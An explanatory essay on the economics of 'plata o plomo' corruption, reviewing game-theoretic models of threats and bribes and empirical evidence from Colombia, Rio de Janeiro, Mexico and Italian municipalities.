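The economist Gordon Tullock observed that interest groups spend very little on political influence compared with what they get out of it, a pattern now known as the Tullock paradox. Dal Bó and colleagues suggest that threats are part of the answer, since officials under pressure sell their favours cheaply. In a companion paper, *Reputation When Threats and Transfers Are Available*, Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2005) argue that a politician may do a favour for a group that could damage his or her career simply to avoid making an enemy of it, even if nobody states the threat. They see the same thing in activist campaigns against companies. A firm may change its policy a great deal in return for a few words of public praise, because its real reward is avoiding the boycott.

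The explanation is sound as far as it goes, but threats explain less of the gap between a favour's value and its price than it may appear. Suppose a favour is worth 1,000 to a lobby and costs the official 100. In the model the lobby pays only 100 even when it cannot threaten anyone, because it makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If it can also threaten harm worth 50 to the official, the price falls to 50. The price is then 950 below the favour's value, but 900 of that gap comes from the assumption that the lobby has all the bargaining power.

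Other economists have explained cheap bribes without threats. *Cheap Bribes and the Corruption Ban*, a 1992 article by J. Mark Ramseyer and Eric Rasmusen that Dal Bó and colleagues cite, treats them as the result of a coordination game among legislators. The price of a bribe alone can't show whether a threat lowered it, because an official whose cost is 50 and who faces no threat sells at the same price as one whose cost is 100 and who faces a threat of 50. Tullock's puzzle was about legal lobbying as well as crime, and the official's cost of granting a favor in return for a campaign contribution may be small.

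### Threats without money

In the earlier *Capture by Threat*, Dal Bó and Di Tella (2003) model groups that can threaten policymakers but not pay them. All policymakers in the model are honest. The best policy changes unpredictably with circumstances, and a policymaker who wants to be re-elected always chooses it if nobody interferes. Once "nasty" interest groups can harass policymakers, good policies survive only in some circumstances, and honest, able leaders may adopt bad policies or delay needed reforms.

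Dal Bó and Di Tella conclude that the public should want to make harassment more expensive and holding office more rewarding. A more rewarding office helps because it strengthens the policymaker's wish to be re-elected, which keeps the policymaker on the right course. They use the same result to explain why political parties exist. It may also be rational for voters to ignore bad press about a politician's private life and to prefer "strong" leaders, since both make threats less effective.

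In a variant of the 2006 model, there is a similar reason to prefer strong leaders, because popular politicians suffer less from any given attack. With the figures above, an officer who feels only half of each punishment is equivalent to one who costs four times as much to punish. The bribe and the break-even value both rise from 50 to 80.

Traffickers pay bribes even though threats work on honest people, because each increase in harm costs more than the last. With no bribe, the customs officer gives in only to a threatened loss of 100. Where half of officers are corruptible, the break-even value with threats alone is then 100, the same as with bribes alone and twice the value with both. Raising the punishment from 50 to 100 adds 75 to its cost, while a bribe of 50 achieves the same thing for 25. Where only a fifth of officers are corruptible, the break-even value is 400 with threats alone,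 compared with 100 with bribes alone and 80 with both.

The bribe can also become negative. In their 2002 working paper, Dal Bó and colleagues contrast their case with an armed robbery, in which the thief demands money under threat of harm and offers nothing in return. Their 2005 paper shows that the two differ only in degree. In its model, the group can inflict a punishment of a fixed size, and an official who is certain to suffer it for refusing will accept any payment above his or her cost minus that punishment. If the favour costs 100 and the punishment is a loss of 130, the official will do the favour and also pay the group up to 30. Whether a group pays like a lobby or collects like a mafia depends on how much harm it can do and how much doing that harm costs.

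### The assumptions behind the discount

**Credibility.** The officer in the model is sure that the group will carry out its threat, even though by then the favour is lost and carrying it out costs the group 25. If the officer thinks there is only an even chance that the group will do it, a threatened loss of 50 counts as 25 and the bribe has to be 75. If the officer thinks the group is bluffing, the bribe has to be 100 again. Credibility is less of a problem for bribes, since the two sides can often exchange the money and the favour at the same time. Dal Bó and colleagues found in 2005 that a group can make its threats believable by building a reputation, even if it deals with only two officials, one after the other.

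In the model, the cost of punishing starts at zero, so a group pays nothing for merely being able to threaten. A real group has to keep armed men on hand, which may also attract more police attention. In the example, threats save the group 25 for each officer it approaches. If the gunmen and the extra police attention cost it more than that, it does better to bribe without threats, which is what the Cali cartel said it did.

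The assumption that the group names the price and the official can't haggle fits some cases badly. It implies that the bribe does not depend on what the favour is worth, so a trafficker with a huge shipment pays the same as one with a small shipment. Yet an arrested kingpin in Veracruz, Mexico, testified to paying 2.5 million dollars a month in bribes, about 75 per cent of his revenue, according to Lessing. Part of that may reflect the number of officials he had to pay, but it does not look like a price set by the buyer. Lessing argues that tougher enforcement lets police officers demand more.

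Dal Bó and colleagues say that their results hold if the official has some bargaining power. The direction does hold, but the discount is smaller. Suppose the favour is worth 300 to the group, granting it costs the official 100, the bribe is in cash at face value, and the two sides split the gains from a deal equally. With no threat, the bribe is 200. If the group can threaten harm of 50, at a cost to itself of 25 if talks fail, the bribe falls to 187.5. The discount is 12.5, instead of the 50 it would be if the official had no bargaining power. It equals half the difference between the harm to the official and the cost to the group, so a threat that would hurt both equally brings no discount. Under these conditions, the official gains 87.5 from a plata o plomo offer, which is less than the 100 from a plain bribe but more than he or she would get with no offer.

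The argument assumes that only one group is threatening the official. If a rival trafficker threatens the customs officer with a loss of 50 for doing the favour, the officer loses 50 either way, and the bribe has to go back up to 100. Where several armed groups want opposite things from the same official, the official can be in great danger and still be expensive to bribe.

In the model, the officer can accept or refuse the bribe, but cannot report the offer, resign or leave the country, all of which Colombian judges did. Any of these options limits what the threat can achieve if it is less bad for the officer than the punishment. If resigning is as bad for the officer as losing 30, a threat of 50 is worth no more to the group than a threat of 30, and the bribe can't go below 70. Going to the police has the same effect if they can protect the officer effectively, and it also exposes the group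 to arrest, which the profit function leaves out. But if the police pass the report on to the traffickers, reporting is more dangerous than refusing, and the officer is left with the two options in the model.

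## Theory: what makes the threat credible, and when it ends in violence

A threat lets the group pay a smaller bribe only if the official believes it. Dal Bó and colleagues assumed in their 2006 model that the group would carry out its threats. But a trafficker who thought only about one case would have no reason to pay to punish an official who had already refused, and an official who realised this would ignore the threat.

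### Punishing one official to frighten the next

In a 2007 paper on reputation, Dal Bó and colleagues model a group that deals with a series of officials, each of whom knows how it treated the earlier ones. The officials think there is some chance that the group is "tough", meaning that it punishes every refusal, even at a loss. Otherwise it is "weak" and punishes only when it expects to gain. A weak group can gain from punishing an official because later officials who know about it can't rule out that the group is tough. The economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson used the same idea in 1982 to explain why an established firm might fight a new competitor at a loss.

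In the paper's numerical example, doing the favour costs each official 3, a punishment costs the official 1.3, and carrying it out costs the group 1. There are ten officials, all able to accept. Without a threat, each bribe would be 3. An official who is certain to be punished for refusing will take 3 − 1.3 = 1.7. The first six officials get that amount, and then the bribe starts to rise. Working backwards from the last official shows why, if the officials think there is a one in ten chance that the group is tough. That assumption produces the same pattern.

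When only one official is left, a weak group has no later officials to impress, so it will not punish. There is a one in ten chance that the group is tough and will, so the official counts the threatened loss of 1.3 as 0.13, and the bribe is 2.87.

Suppose a weak group has five officials left to bribe, and the first refuses. If the group doesn't punish the refusal, it reveals that it is weak and must pay the other four the full 3 each, or 12 in all. If it does, the four still think it may be tough, and their bribes total 10.42. Punishment costs the group 1 but saves it 1.58 in bribes, so even a weak group carries it out. The first official knows this and settles for 1.7.

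With four left, the same calculation gives a saving of only 0.69, so a weak group no longer gains by punishing every refusal. But if officials expected a weak group never to punish, a punishment would prove that the group was tough and the last three bribes would fall to 1.7 each, so a weak group would gain by punishing. In Dal Bó and colleagues' solution, the weak group therefore punishes some of the time. Because a weak group might not have punished, a punishment raises the officials' estimate that the group is tough from 10 per cent to about 15 per cent, which lowers later bribes just enough to cover the cost of punishing.

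| Officials left, including this one | Chance that a refusal brings punishment | Bribe |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 5 | Certain | 1.70 |
| 4 | 69% | 2.11 |
| 3 | 30% | 2.61 |
| 2 | 13% | 2.83 |
| 1 | 10% | 2.87 |

The group pays 20.6 in total instead of 30 and never hurts anyone, because every official takes the money. If some officials cannot accept a bribe, the group punishes them violently to keep its reputation. But it has a little less reason to punish, since a frightening reputation saves money only on officials who can take a bribe. If a fifth of officials could not, a weak group would be sure to punish only while at least six officials remained, instead of five.

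In Kreps and Wilson's model, the established firm cannot pay anyone, and a reputation too weak to keep competitors out earns it nothing. A group that bribes officials can offer slightly smaller bribes even if they fear it only slightly. This is why a reputation for toughness is profitable even with only two officials, however unlikely they think it is that the group is tough.

As before, the official pays the group when the punishment is larger than the cost of doing the favour. If the punishment in the example were 4 instead of 1.3, each of the first eight officials would do the favour and pay the group 1. The ninth would receive 1.4 and the tenth 2.6. The group would thus switch from extortion to bribery for the last two officials without changing its methods.

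Dal Bó and colleagues applied this to a corrupt judge. In January 1990 the law professor Ian Ayres accused Thomas Maloney, the presiding judge in a court in Cook County, Illinois, of extortion during a hearing there. Maloney had taken bribes in some cases and sentenced more people to death than any other judge in the county. Two of them, William Bracy and Roger Collins, asked for a new trial, arguing that his corruption in other cases had given him a reason to be harsh with defendants who did not pay. The appeals judge Richard Posner was not persuaded, because an incentive to favour the prosecution did not show that Maloney had favoured it more than he would have anyway.

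In the model such a judge does sentence defendants more harshly than they deserve, because harshness towards one who refuses to pay makes the next willing to pay more. Dal Bó and colleagues conclude that courts should review the past trials of any judge found to have taken bribes. Their result is strongest for defendants who turned down a demand. But Ayres was also concerned about defendants with whom Maloney had never discussed a deal, and later defendants learn little from a harsh sentence in such a case about what happens to those who refuse. The Supreme Court later overturned the appeals court's ruling against Bracy, but did not consider the argument about reputation.

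The model may have solutions besides the one the paper describes, and several of its assumptions favour the group. It assumes that everyone knows how many officials are still to come and can see who refused and what happened next. Colombian officials could seldom see that much. Bonilla Pardo could clearly tie barely half of the attacks on judges and lawyers to the victim's work, and even then an outsider would not know whether the victim had turned down money. A murder with several possible explanations adds less to any one cartel's reputation. But officials who already think a group is dangerous need less proof. Dal Bó and colleagues point out that a group can strengthen this initial belief by recruiting people known for carrying out threats, as some activist organisations do when they advertise their leaders' records.

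### When the police name the price

In Lessing's model, the police demand a bribe and the cartel decides whether to pay. If it doesn't pay, the police enforce the law and seize part of its profits. The police don't know how much the cartel has earned, so they sometimes demand more than the cartel is willing to pay, and the deal fails.

Suppose the cartel's profits are equally likely to be anything between zero and Y, and that enforcement costs it a share h of them. A cartel that has earned y will pay any demand up to hy, so the chance that it pays a demand of b is 1 − b/(hY). As in the 2006 model, taking the bribe costs the officer c. If the cartel shoots back when the officer enforces, the officer suffers p. A deal is therefore worth b − c + p more to the officer than no deal, and the officer's best demand makes (hY − b)(b − c + p) as large as possible. The product is largest when its two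 factors are equal, which gives

b = (hY + c − p)/2.

If the cartel hides instead of fighting, p is zero and the demand is (hY + c)/2. The threat of pain lowers the bribe by half of p. In the 2006 model it lowered the bribe by all of p, because the group set the bribe. Lessing adds that violence that protects the cartel's goods without harming the police also lowers the bribe, because it reduces h and therefore the amount the police can threaten to take.

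The table uses profits between 0 and 200, a cost to the officer of 20, and a harm to the officer of 40 when the cartel fights.

| Cartel's response to enforcement | Share of profits the police can seize | Bribe the police demand | How often no deal is reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hides | 50% | 60 | 60% |
| Hides | 80% | 90 | 56% |
| Fights | 50% | 40 | 40% |
| Fights | 80% | 70 | 44% |

A crackdown that lets the police seize 80 per cent of profits instead of 50 raises the bribe by 30 whether the cartel hides or fights, because the cartel has more to lose. But it makes deals fail less often with a cartel that hides and more often with one that fights, and each failure with a fighting cartel is a shootout. An officer with no scruples and no fear would do best to demand half of the most the cartel could lose, and half of all deals would fail. Scruples push the demand above that level, and fear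 of being shot pulls it below. Both matter less as the money at stake grows, so the failure rate moves towards half, from above with a cartel that hides and from below with one that fights.

Violence thus rises in this way only if officers fear the cartel more than they fear exposure or a guilty conscience, so that p is greater than c. Lessing expects this where corruption is rampant, because an officer whose colleagues all take bribes runs little risk of punishment for doing the same.

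### Why a cartel takes up arms

The increase in the example is small, from 40 to 44 per cent. A crackdown can do more damage by persuading a hiding cartel to start fighting. In Lessing's full model, the cartel decides how many weapons to buy before the police make their demand, and the police can see what it has bought. With enough weapons, the cartel loses less by fighting than by running away, so the police have good reason to believe that it will fight, even without relying on its reputation.

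There is some evidence that fighting protects goods more than it hurts the police. In Rio de Janeiro in 2007 and 2008, the police killed about 40 civilians for every officer they lost. A Mexican army commander wondered whether the gunmen in similarly one-sided shootouts were delaying his troops while others moved the drugs. But protecting goods does not explain why traffickers would murder a judge who has already passed sentence, since no drugs remain to be saved. Lessing accepts that explaining purely punitive violence would require a model of repeated dealings, which the reputation paper supplies.

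Lessing illustrates the choice between hiding and fighting with a numerical simulation. Under light enforcement, the police demand a bribe of 4.7 from a cartel that hides and 1.9 from one that is ready to fight. The cartel still hides, because it pays the 4.7 only 20 per cent of the time, an average of 0.94, and a smaller bribe would not make up for the price of weapons and the trouble they bring. After a crackdown, the police demand 7 from a cartel that hides, and it would pay 44 per cent of the time, an average of 3.08. The cartel is now better off arming itself, and it ends up fighting 30 per cent of the time.

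Both bribes and violence become more common. Bribes do so because an armed cartel reaches a deal 70 per cent of the time. The cartel and the police together would still be better off if the cartel stayed unarmed and the police asked for less. The police cannot commit to this, because they would gain by demanding more from an unarmed cartel.

In some places the threat may be so frightening that the police never enforce the law. Lessing calls this "coerced peace" and thinks it describes Colombia in the early 1980s, when officials were too afraid of Escobar to prosecute him. A note to a judge in a 1985 extradition case demanded a favourable decision and warned, "we will not accept that you resign". This ruled out resignation, one of the escapes that would otherwise limit what a threat can achieve.

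In the model, open violence begins if the state greatly increases its pressure in such a place. Bonilla Pardo's count is consistent with this, since murders and attempted murders of legal officials tripled after the government began extraditing traffickers, though traffickers were not the only attackers. Lessing also suggests that hiding judges' identities encouraged officials to pursue Escobar and may have contributed to the killings. The count supports this less, since murders and attempts did not rise after the 1990 decree that introduced faceless judges.

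### Violence in the 2006 model

Lessing writes that in Dal Bó and colleagues' 2006 model, "bribe agreements are always reached, so there is no violence in equilibrium". In other words, no one gets hurt if everyone behaves as the model predicts. This is true only if every official can accept a bribe, because the group punishes those who cannot.

Lessing is right that officials who can accept a bribe always do, and that the state does not attack the group. But in his own model, violence instead comes from failed bargaining between a cartel and police who are willing to take its money. A murdered policeman may have been honest, or he may have asked for too large a bribe.

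### Conditional repression

Lessing's main proposal for reducing the violence is conditional repression, which means coming down harder on cartels that attack the state than on those that don't. In the example above, suppose the police can seize 80 per cent of profits whether the cartel fights or hides. Counting seizures and bribes, the cartel loses 65 on average if it hides and 55 if it fights, so it will fight if the weapons cost less than 10. If the police instead seize 80 per cent from a cartel that fights and only 20 per cent from one that hides, the cartel loses 19 on average by hiding and still loses 55 by fighting, so fighting isn't worthwhile even if the weapons are free.

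In the full model, enough conditionality always makes the cartel hide. So does enough force, even if it falls on all cartels equally, because the cartel would need too many weapons to resist it. If the state falls short on both, heavy spending on repression can increase violence. Lessing doubts that most states could afford enough force to make cartels hide, or that their citizens would accept it.

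Conditional repression has drawbacks. In the example, the cartel is much better off, but the officers lose most of their bribe income, since they can demand only 30 and the cartel pays only a quarter of the time. Police may therefore oppose the policy, and voters may see it as a deal with traffickers. Lessing also finds that an anti-corruption drive can backfire. If taking bribes becomes riskier, officers charge more, which makes hiding less attractive to the cartel and may push it towards plata o plomo threats.

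### Rio de Janeiro

Before 2008, police in Rio de Janeiro's favelas, the city's slums, used lethal force with little regard to what traffickers did. Lessing cites Ignácio Cano's study of police shootings of people whom officers had described as armed opponents. Cano argued that officers shooting in self-defence would have wounded more people than they killed, as police in American cities do. In the favelas, they killed more than eight non-white people for each one they wounded. A survey of 230 drug traffickers found that 68 per cent had been in an armed confrontation with the police and 54 per cent had suffered police extortion, while 53 per cent had been arrested.

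In 2008 the state government introduced a strategy called Pacification, under which it announced in advance which favelas its forces would occupy. This gave traffickers time to flee or put away their guns. The police units that stayed behind put reducing violence ahead of stopping drug sales. In November 2010, about 2,700 police and soldiers prepared to enter the Alemão favelas, where about 1,000 traffickers had gathered, and force commanders warned of a bloodbath. The operation took a few hours and three people died. A year later, government forces took Rocinha, Rio's largest favela, without firing a shot. By 2012 violence between cartels and the state had fallen by 68 per cent. Residents told researchers that traffickers were still there but had put away their guns.

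An earlier experiment suggests the same thing. In 2001 police in a handful of favelas left traffickers alone if they did not carry guns openly, sell drugs near schools or employ children. Homicides fell to zero in the first year. In 2003 a hard-liner replaced the programme's commander, police violence rose, and traffickers went back to confronting the police.

Besides changing conditionality, pacification brought overwhelming numbers of troops and newly trained recruits, and by Lessing's own model enough force could have made the traffickers hide. His best reply is that before 2008 traffickers often fought Rio's elite police unit although it outmatched them. He also argues that the traffickers changed too quickly for better relations with residents to be the cause. From 2013, traffickers in the larger pacified favelas partly returned to fighting. Lessing's explanation, which may be right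 but came after the event, is that a shortage of trained police weakened conditionality as the programme spread.

The evidence is also almost entirely about shooting. The model makes predictions about the price of bribes, but Lessing has no record of what police charged before and after Pacification. Some of the fall in violence must reflect police shooting less, since police killings make up much of the total.

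### Mexico

For most of the twentieth century the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) governed Mexico, and a political police force, the Federal Security Directorate, taxed the drug trade on its behalf. Traffickers who followed the rules paid and carried on, and those who attacked officials were swiftly punished. According to testimony before an American grand jury, police agencies watched workers weigh the marijuana from one large plantation and took $12 a pound for the federal police and $17 for the state police. By having the crop weighed, the police learned what the traffickers could afford, which removed the uncertainty that makes deals fail in Lessing's model. When police arrested Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, the country's leading trafficker, in 1989, he neither resisted nor took revenge.

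The Directorate closed in 1985 after corruption scandals, and the PRI gradually lost control of towns, states and finally, in 2000, the presidency. Rival parties then ran different police forces, which made it hard to offer traffickers consistent treatment. Ríos (2011), in *Why are Mexican mayors getting killed by traffickers?*, also linked the violence to political institutions. In the paper's formal model, federalism changes the price and number of bribes, and so the incentive to attack politicians.

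President Felipe Calderón, who took office in December 2006, sent the army against all the cartels equally, promising "no truce and no quarter". He divided the most wanted traffickers among agencies that competed to catch them. Killings between cartels and the state rose tenfold during his term. Some evidence suggests that a more selective policy worked better. In 2011 the government began to concentrate on the Zetas, the most brazen cartel, though it denied doing so. A captured Zeta leader later described ordering his men in Veracruz to lie low when federal forces arrived.

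The evidence from Mexico is stronger for the claim that repression became less conditional than for the claim that cartels were fighting for cheaper bribes. Most of the killing had another purpose, as Lessing (2014), in *The Logic of Violence in Drug Wars*, puts the share of drug-related homicides that were among cartels at about 88 per cent. He also compared attacks on the state with cocaine seizures to test whether the attacks were merely defensive, and found only a weak relationship. He takes this as a sign that cartels use violence to deter enforcement, but admits that successful defence could produce the same pattern, since a cartel that fights well loses less cocaine.

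Other scholars think the state's actions explain too little. Chicago Policy Review's *Drug Cartels, Politics, and Violence in Mexico* (2021) describes work by the political scientists Guillermo Trejo and Sandra Ley, who argue that cartels attack local officials because they want to govern. They reject the view that cartels do so mainly in self-defence against the state, and find it insufficient to say that cartels punish officials who protect a rival or need money for their wars. A cartel that wants to govern might kill a mayor who would have taken a bribe, in order to install somebody else, and neither conditional repression nor paying mayors more would necessarily stop it.

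### Learning who can be bought

The group in the 2006 model never learns in advance who is corruptible, but the cartels in *Getting a Hand By Cutting Them Off* (Zachary and Spaniel 2018) can find out. Politicians decide how strictly the police enforce the law, and cartels bribe them to relax enforcement. After an election, the cartels have to spend money learning how corruptible the new politicians are, and some of their bribes fail. They increase their violence only after a bribe succeeds, so violence should grow the longer a party stays in office. Using data on Mexican homicides and political tenure, Zachary and Spaniel estimate that each additional year of tenure after an election brings 948 more homicides nationwide.

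These are mostly attacks on rivals, which the bribe makes safer for the cartel. In Lessing's model, by contrast, cartels attack the police to lower the price of a bribe. Violence can therefore occur under both honest and bribed politicians, for opposite reasons. The estimate supports the idea that cartels need time to find willing politicians, but it cannot show that bribes were the cause. Parties do not stay in office at random, and cartels may gain strength over the same years for reasons unrelated to the mayor.

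A cartel that learns which officials take money can avoid approaching the rest, and in the 2006 model, fewer refusals lead to harsher threats and smaller bribes. Officials who have been in office for years should therefore get worse offers than newcomers, but this is hard to test because only the cartels and the officials know what was offered.

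## Statistical studies: bribes, attacks and officials' pay

Because the terms of plata o plomo offers are secret, statisticians have to study the practice indirectly. They count attacks that reach the newspapers, public contracts that look rigged, and companies in tax havens that may hold bribes. Much of the best data comes from Italy, where mafias seek town hall contracts and the non-governmental organisation Avviso Pubblico has recorded attacks on local politicians since 2010.

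### A pay rise at 5,000 inhabitants

In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2025) studied how higher pay for local politicians affects corruption and violence. The study appeared in the February 2026 issue of the *American Economic Journal: Economic Policy*.

Italian law ties a mayor's pay to the town's population at the last census. A mayor earns 2,170 euros a month before tax in a town of just under 5,000 people and 2,790 in one of just over 5,000, a rise of 28.6 per cent. (Both figures are 10 per cent lower in the 2023 working paper by Pulejo and Querubín.) Members of the mayor's cabinet, who run departments such as public works and waste, get a larger rise, because their pay goes from 20 to 50 per cent of the mayor's. Town councillors, who sit in the local assembly, receive the same attendance fee on both sides of the threshold.

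A town of 5,050 people is much like a town of 4,950, so if attacks or contracts change abruptly at 5,000, the pay rise is a likely cause. Pulejo and Querubín tested for such a change with a regression discontinuity design. They fitted one line to the towns below the threshold and another to the towns above it, gave the nearest towns the most weight, and measured the gap between the lines at 5,000. One of their main estimates uses 693 towns below the threshold and 437 above it, all within about 1,400 inhabitants of it.

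The method fails if town halls can inflate their population figures to get the higher pay, or if the two groups of towns differ in other ways. Pulejo and Querubín found no unusual cluster of towns just above 5,000 residents. They also compared about thirty characteristics from before the pay change, including earlier mafia activity. Only the number of foreign residents differed at the threshold, and chance would produce one or two such differences.

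Avviso Pubblico's reports list 3,051 attacks on public officials between 2014 and 2020. Pulejo and Querubín removed those in which ordinary citizens attacked officials over grievances such as a refused benefit. That left 2,464 attacks, which they attribute to criminal groups. Few of these resemble what Colombian judges faced. About 45 per cent were threats, most of the rest damaged property, often by setting fire to a car, and one was a murder.

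### More attacks on better-paid mayors

Mayors and cabinet members in towns just above the threshold were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer at least one attack over the seven years, according to the American Economic Association's *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026). Without adjustment for other differences between towns, the estimate is 7.5 points. Judging by the spread of the data, only about 5 per cent of towns just below the threshold had any attack, so the risk roughly doubles above it. There was about one extra attack for every seven towns.

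Attacks on councillors did not increase, which fits the explanation, since their pay does not change. Attacks on unelected officials such as police officers and attacks by ordinary citizens did not increase either. The last result is evidence against another possible explanation, that better-paid politicians made more unpopular decisions.

The results for other cabinet members fit less well. Their pay rises by more than the mayor's, both in euros and in proportion, but their risk of attack rises by only about 2 points, which could be chance. Pulejo and Querubín suggest that criminal groups concentrate on whoever has the most power. That is plausible, but it means the danger does not simply grow with the size of the pay rise.

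The effect is concentrated in Sicily, Calabria and Campania, the regions where Italy's oldest mafias began. Pulejo and Querubín estimate it at 0.71 standard deviations there and 0.14 in the rest of the country, where it could be due to chance. This is good evidence that mafias are responsible, but it also means the clearest evidence comes from fewer than 200 towns. When Pulejo and Querubín fitted curves instead of straight lines, the estimates stayed about the same size but became much less certain, and the one that adjusts for other differences between towns was no longer statistically significant.

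### Cleaner contracts

Pulejo and Querubín then looked for signs of corruption in more than half a million public contracts from 2013 to 2020. One sign is a contract valued just below a level at which scrutiny increases. Below 40,000 euros, a town can award a contract without competition, and the national anti-corruption authority does not monitor it. Below 150,000 euros, the police do not check the bidders for mafia links. Below 200,000 euros, the town can invite fewer firms to bid.

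Pulejo and Querubín measured this bunching by taking the share of a town's contracts worth up to 10,000 euros less than each of the three thresholds, subtracting the share worth up to 10,000 euros more, and adding the results. For public works, the total was 5 to 6 percentage points lower in towns just above 5,000 inhabitants.

These towns also invited about a quarter more firms to bid for public works when they negotiated with selected bidders. The winning firms were about 4 percentage points less likely to subcontract work, which happened in 19 per cent of public works contracts nationally. Criminal firms in Italy often get paid through subcontracts, because they can charge more for the work than the price in the winning bid.

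Contracts for goods and services, which interest mafia firms less, showed no clear change on any of the three measures. Public works contracts from 2007 to 2011, before the 2011 census had changed anyone's pay, showed no clear change either.

The figures for the separate thresholds make the link to organised crime less clear. Almost all of the fall in bunching for public works came at 40,000 euros, where the requirement for competition begins. Bunching did not change at 150,000 euros, the one threshold that directly concerns mafia firms. Mafia firms benefit from winning small contracts without competition, but so do firms run by the mayor's friends or relatives. Better-paid mayors may have cut back on ordinary favouritism as much as on favours to criminals.

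Evidence that higher pay reduces corruption also comes from countries besides Italy. Klasnja, Fazekas and Al-Shaibani (2026), in *Revisiting the Link between Politicians' Salaries and Corruption*, studied 2.4 million contracts in eleven European Union countries, where mayors' pay rises at 97 population thresholds, by about 15 per cent on average. They scored each contract from 0 to 1 for warning signs such as a single bidder or a very short deadline. At the 25 thresholds where no other rule changes, the average score fell from about 0.12 to 0.04, but this estimate comes from only 165 towns. With all the thresholds included, the score fell by 0.02. The effect was larger where pay rose more, and it was concentrated in the more corrupt regions.

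Earlier research had mixed results, including a study of Peru that found worse local government where mayors earned more. Klasnja and colleagues did not study attacks, so it remains unknown whether higher pay also endangers mayors in the other ten countries.

### Other rules that change at 5,000

In Italy, officials' pay changes at 5,000 inhabitants, and four other rules have also differed between municipalities above and below that threshold.

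Until 2013, national limits on spending applied only to towns with more than 5,000 residents. Pulejo and Querubín therefore counted attacks only from 2014, when the limits covered nearly all towns.

A 2012 law required larger towns to have more gender-balanced lists of council candidates. If the law had provoked the violence, councillors would probably have suffered more attacks, but they did not.

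Towns with fewer than 5,000 residents were also supposed to provide some services jointly with their neighbours, which might have left them with fewer contracts worth fighting over, but they did not award fewer contracts than larger towns. The effect on attacks grew to between 9 and 10 percentage points when Pulejo and Querubín excluded every town in such a partnership.

The hardest rule to set aside is a 2011 law that required towns with more than 5,000 people to have their budgets reviewed by accountants with at least five years' experience, instead of two. Stricter auditors could produce the same pattern in the data by making contracts cleaner and frustrating criminals. The new auditors started at different times in different towns, so Pulejo and Querubín repeated the analysis using only the attacks that came before they arrived. The estimated effect was between 1 and 2 percentage points,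 which is similar to the main result relative to the smaller number of attacks. The test is imprecise because it uses only 30 per cent of the attacks. It makes auditors an unlikely explanation for all of the violence, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement in contracts is due to them.

### The same mayors, behaving differently

Higher pay might attract more honest candidates, or it might make the same people behave more honestly. Pulejo and Querubín compared sixteen characteristics of mayors on either side of the threshold, including age, education, occupation and party. The only difference was that fewer mayors above it had the support of right-wing or far-right parties. That may explain some of the fall in bunching, since right-wing mayors did more of it, but they were not attacked less often.

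Among mayors who were in office in 2011 and stayed on afterwards, those in towns above the threshold bunched fewer contracts after the pay rise but not before it. They also seem to have invited more firms, though this result is less certain. Subcontracting did not clearly change. Part of the difference may come from the spending limits, which applied unequally until 2013.

Pulejo and Querubín found little difference between first-term mayors and second-term mayors, who could not run again, even though a mayor who wants to be re-elected has a further reason to protect a well-paid job. They conclude that higher pay mainly makes bribes less attractive, because an official with a good salary needs the money less and has less reason to risk prosecution for it.

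### Why pay can reduce corruption and increase attacks

In the extension of Dal Bó and colleagues' 2006 model, officials who are caught lose their pay, so a better-paid official risks more by doing the group a favour. The group then has to offer a larger bribe, threaten greater harm, or both.

The Italian pay rise is large enough for this to matter, at 37,200 euros over a five-year term. If a new mayor thinks a corrupt deal carries a 5 per cent chance of being caught and immediately losing the job, the pay rise raises the expected cost of the deal by up to 1,860 euros. Bribes in Italian public procurement are typically between 2,000 and 3,000 euros, according to the anti-corruption authority's figures, which Pulejo and Querubín cite.

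Higher pay could also work in two other ways. A better-off official may care less about any given sum, which makes bribes a more expensive way to apply pressure. And some officials who used to take bribes may start refusing them at any price. The table shows what each change would do to the customs officers in the earlier example, where the favour costs an officer 100, half of officers can accept, and the values of favours are spread evenly between 0 and 200.

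| Effect of higher pay | Bribe | Threatened harm | Break-even value | Officers who do the favour | Officers attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Officers have more to lose, so the favour costs them 120 | 60 | 60 | 72 | 32% | 32% |
| Officers care less about money, so bribing costs the group twice as much | 33 | 67 | 67 | 33% | 33% |
| Fewer officers can accept (40 per cent instead of 50) | 60 | 40 | 60 | 28% | 42% |

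Corruption falls in every case, but attacks rise only if more officers refuse. If officers have more to lose or care less about money, fewer groups find it worth approaching them, though officers who still get an offer face a harsher threat. Groups attack only officers who refuse, so when they make fewer offers, fewer officers get hurt.

The 2006 model therefore explains harsher threats more easily than the more frequent attacks in the Italian data. Refusals might have risen because better pay made some mayors unwilling to take any bribe. The groups may also have misjudged the mayors, which the model rules out. In the example, an officer whose cost has risen to 120 will refuse a group that still offers 50 and threatens 50, and the group must then attack or lose credibility.

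Misjudgement would also help explain why the effects of higher pay do not last. Pulejo and Querubín analysed each year of a mayor's five-year term separately and found that the effects subside after three years. A group that learns a mayor's price during the term would get fewer refusals later on. Alternatively, mayors who started out honest may give in to the attacks. Pulejo and Querubín also note that towns award few contracts in the last year of a term, which leaves less to fight over. That can explain why attacks fall in the fifth year, but not why the effects of higher pay are already gone in the fourth.

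If attacks wear mayors down, a pay rise leads to about three years of less corrupt contracts, but also to more burnt cars and threatening letters. Pulejo and Querubín recommend combining higher pay with better protection for officials. Protection pushes criminal groups towards bribes, which higher pay makes less effective.

### Attacks before and after elections

A group can use violence before an election to influence who wins, or after it to influence the winner. Dal Bó and colleagues' bribery model covers the second case, because the group deals with an official already in office.

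Daniele and Dipoppa (2017), in *Mafia, elections and violence against politicians*, studied the 1,111 attacks in Avviso Pubblico's reports for 2010 to 2014, excluding 2012, when the organisation collected its data differently and found far fewer cases. Italian towns vote at different times, so Daniele and Dipoppa could separate the effect of an election from that of the season or year.

In Calabria, Campania and Sicily, attacks peaked in the month after a local election, rising by about half a standard deviation. The rest of Italy had no such peak, and in the three regions it came mainly from towns where the election had brought in a new government. Within 45 days of taking office, a new mayor has to name a cabinet, present a programme and appoint the town's representatives to other bodies, so this is a good time to apply pressure. A re-elected government has probably already come to terms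 with the local mafia.

The pattern fits the idea that groups use early violence to make later threats believable. But Daniele and Dipoppa acknowledge that the attacks may instead be a reaction to the new government ending an arrangement the mafia had with the previous one. The two explanations are hard to separate because both predict attacks soon after a change of government.

Daniele and Dipoppa also checked whether groups escalate when a politician holds out. Of 22 mayors attacked more than once, only four suffered a more serious attack after a milder one. The sample is small, but it does not support the idea that groups increase the punishment until the official gives in.

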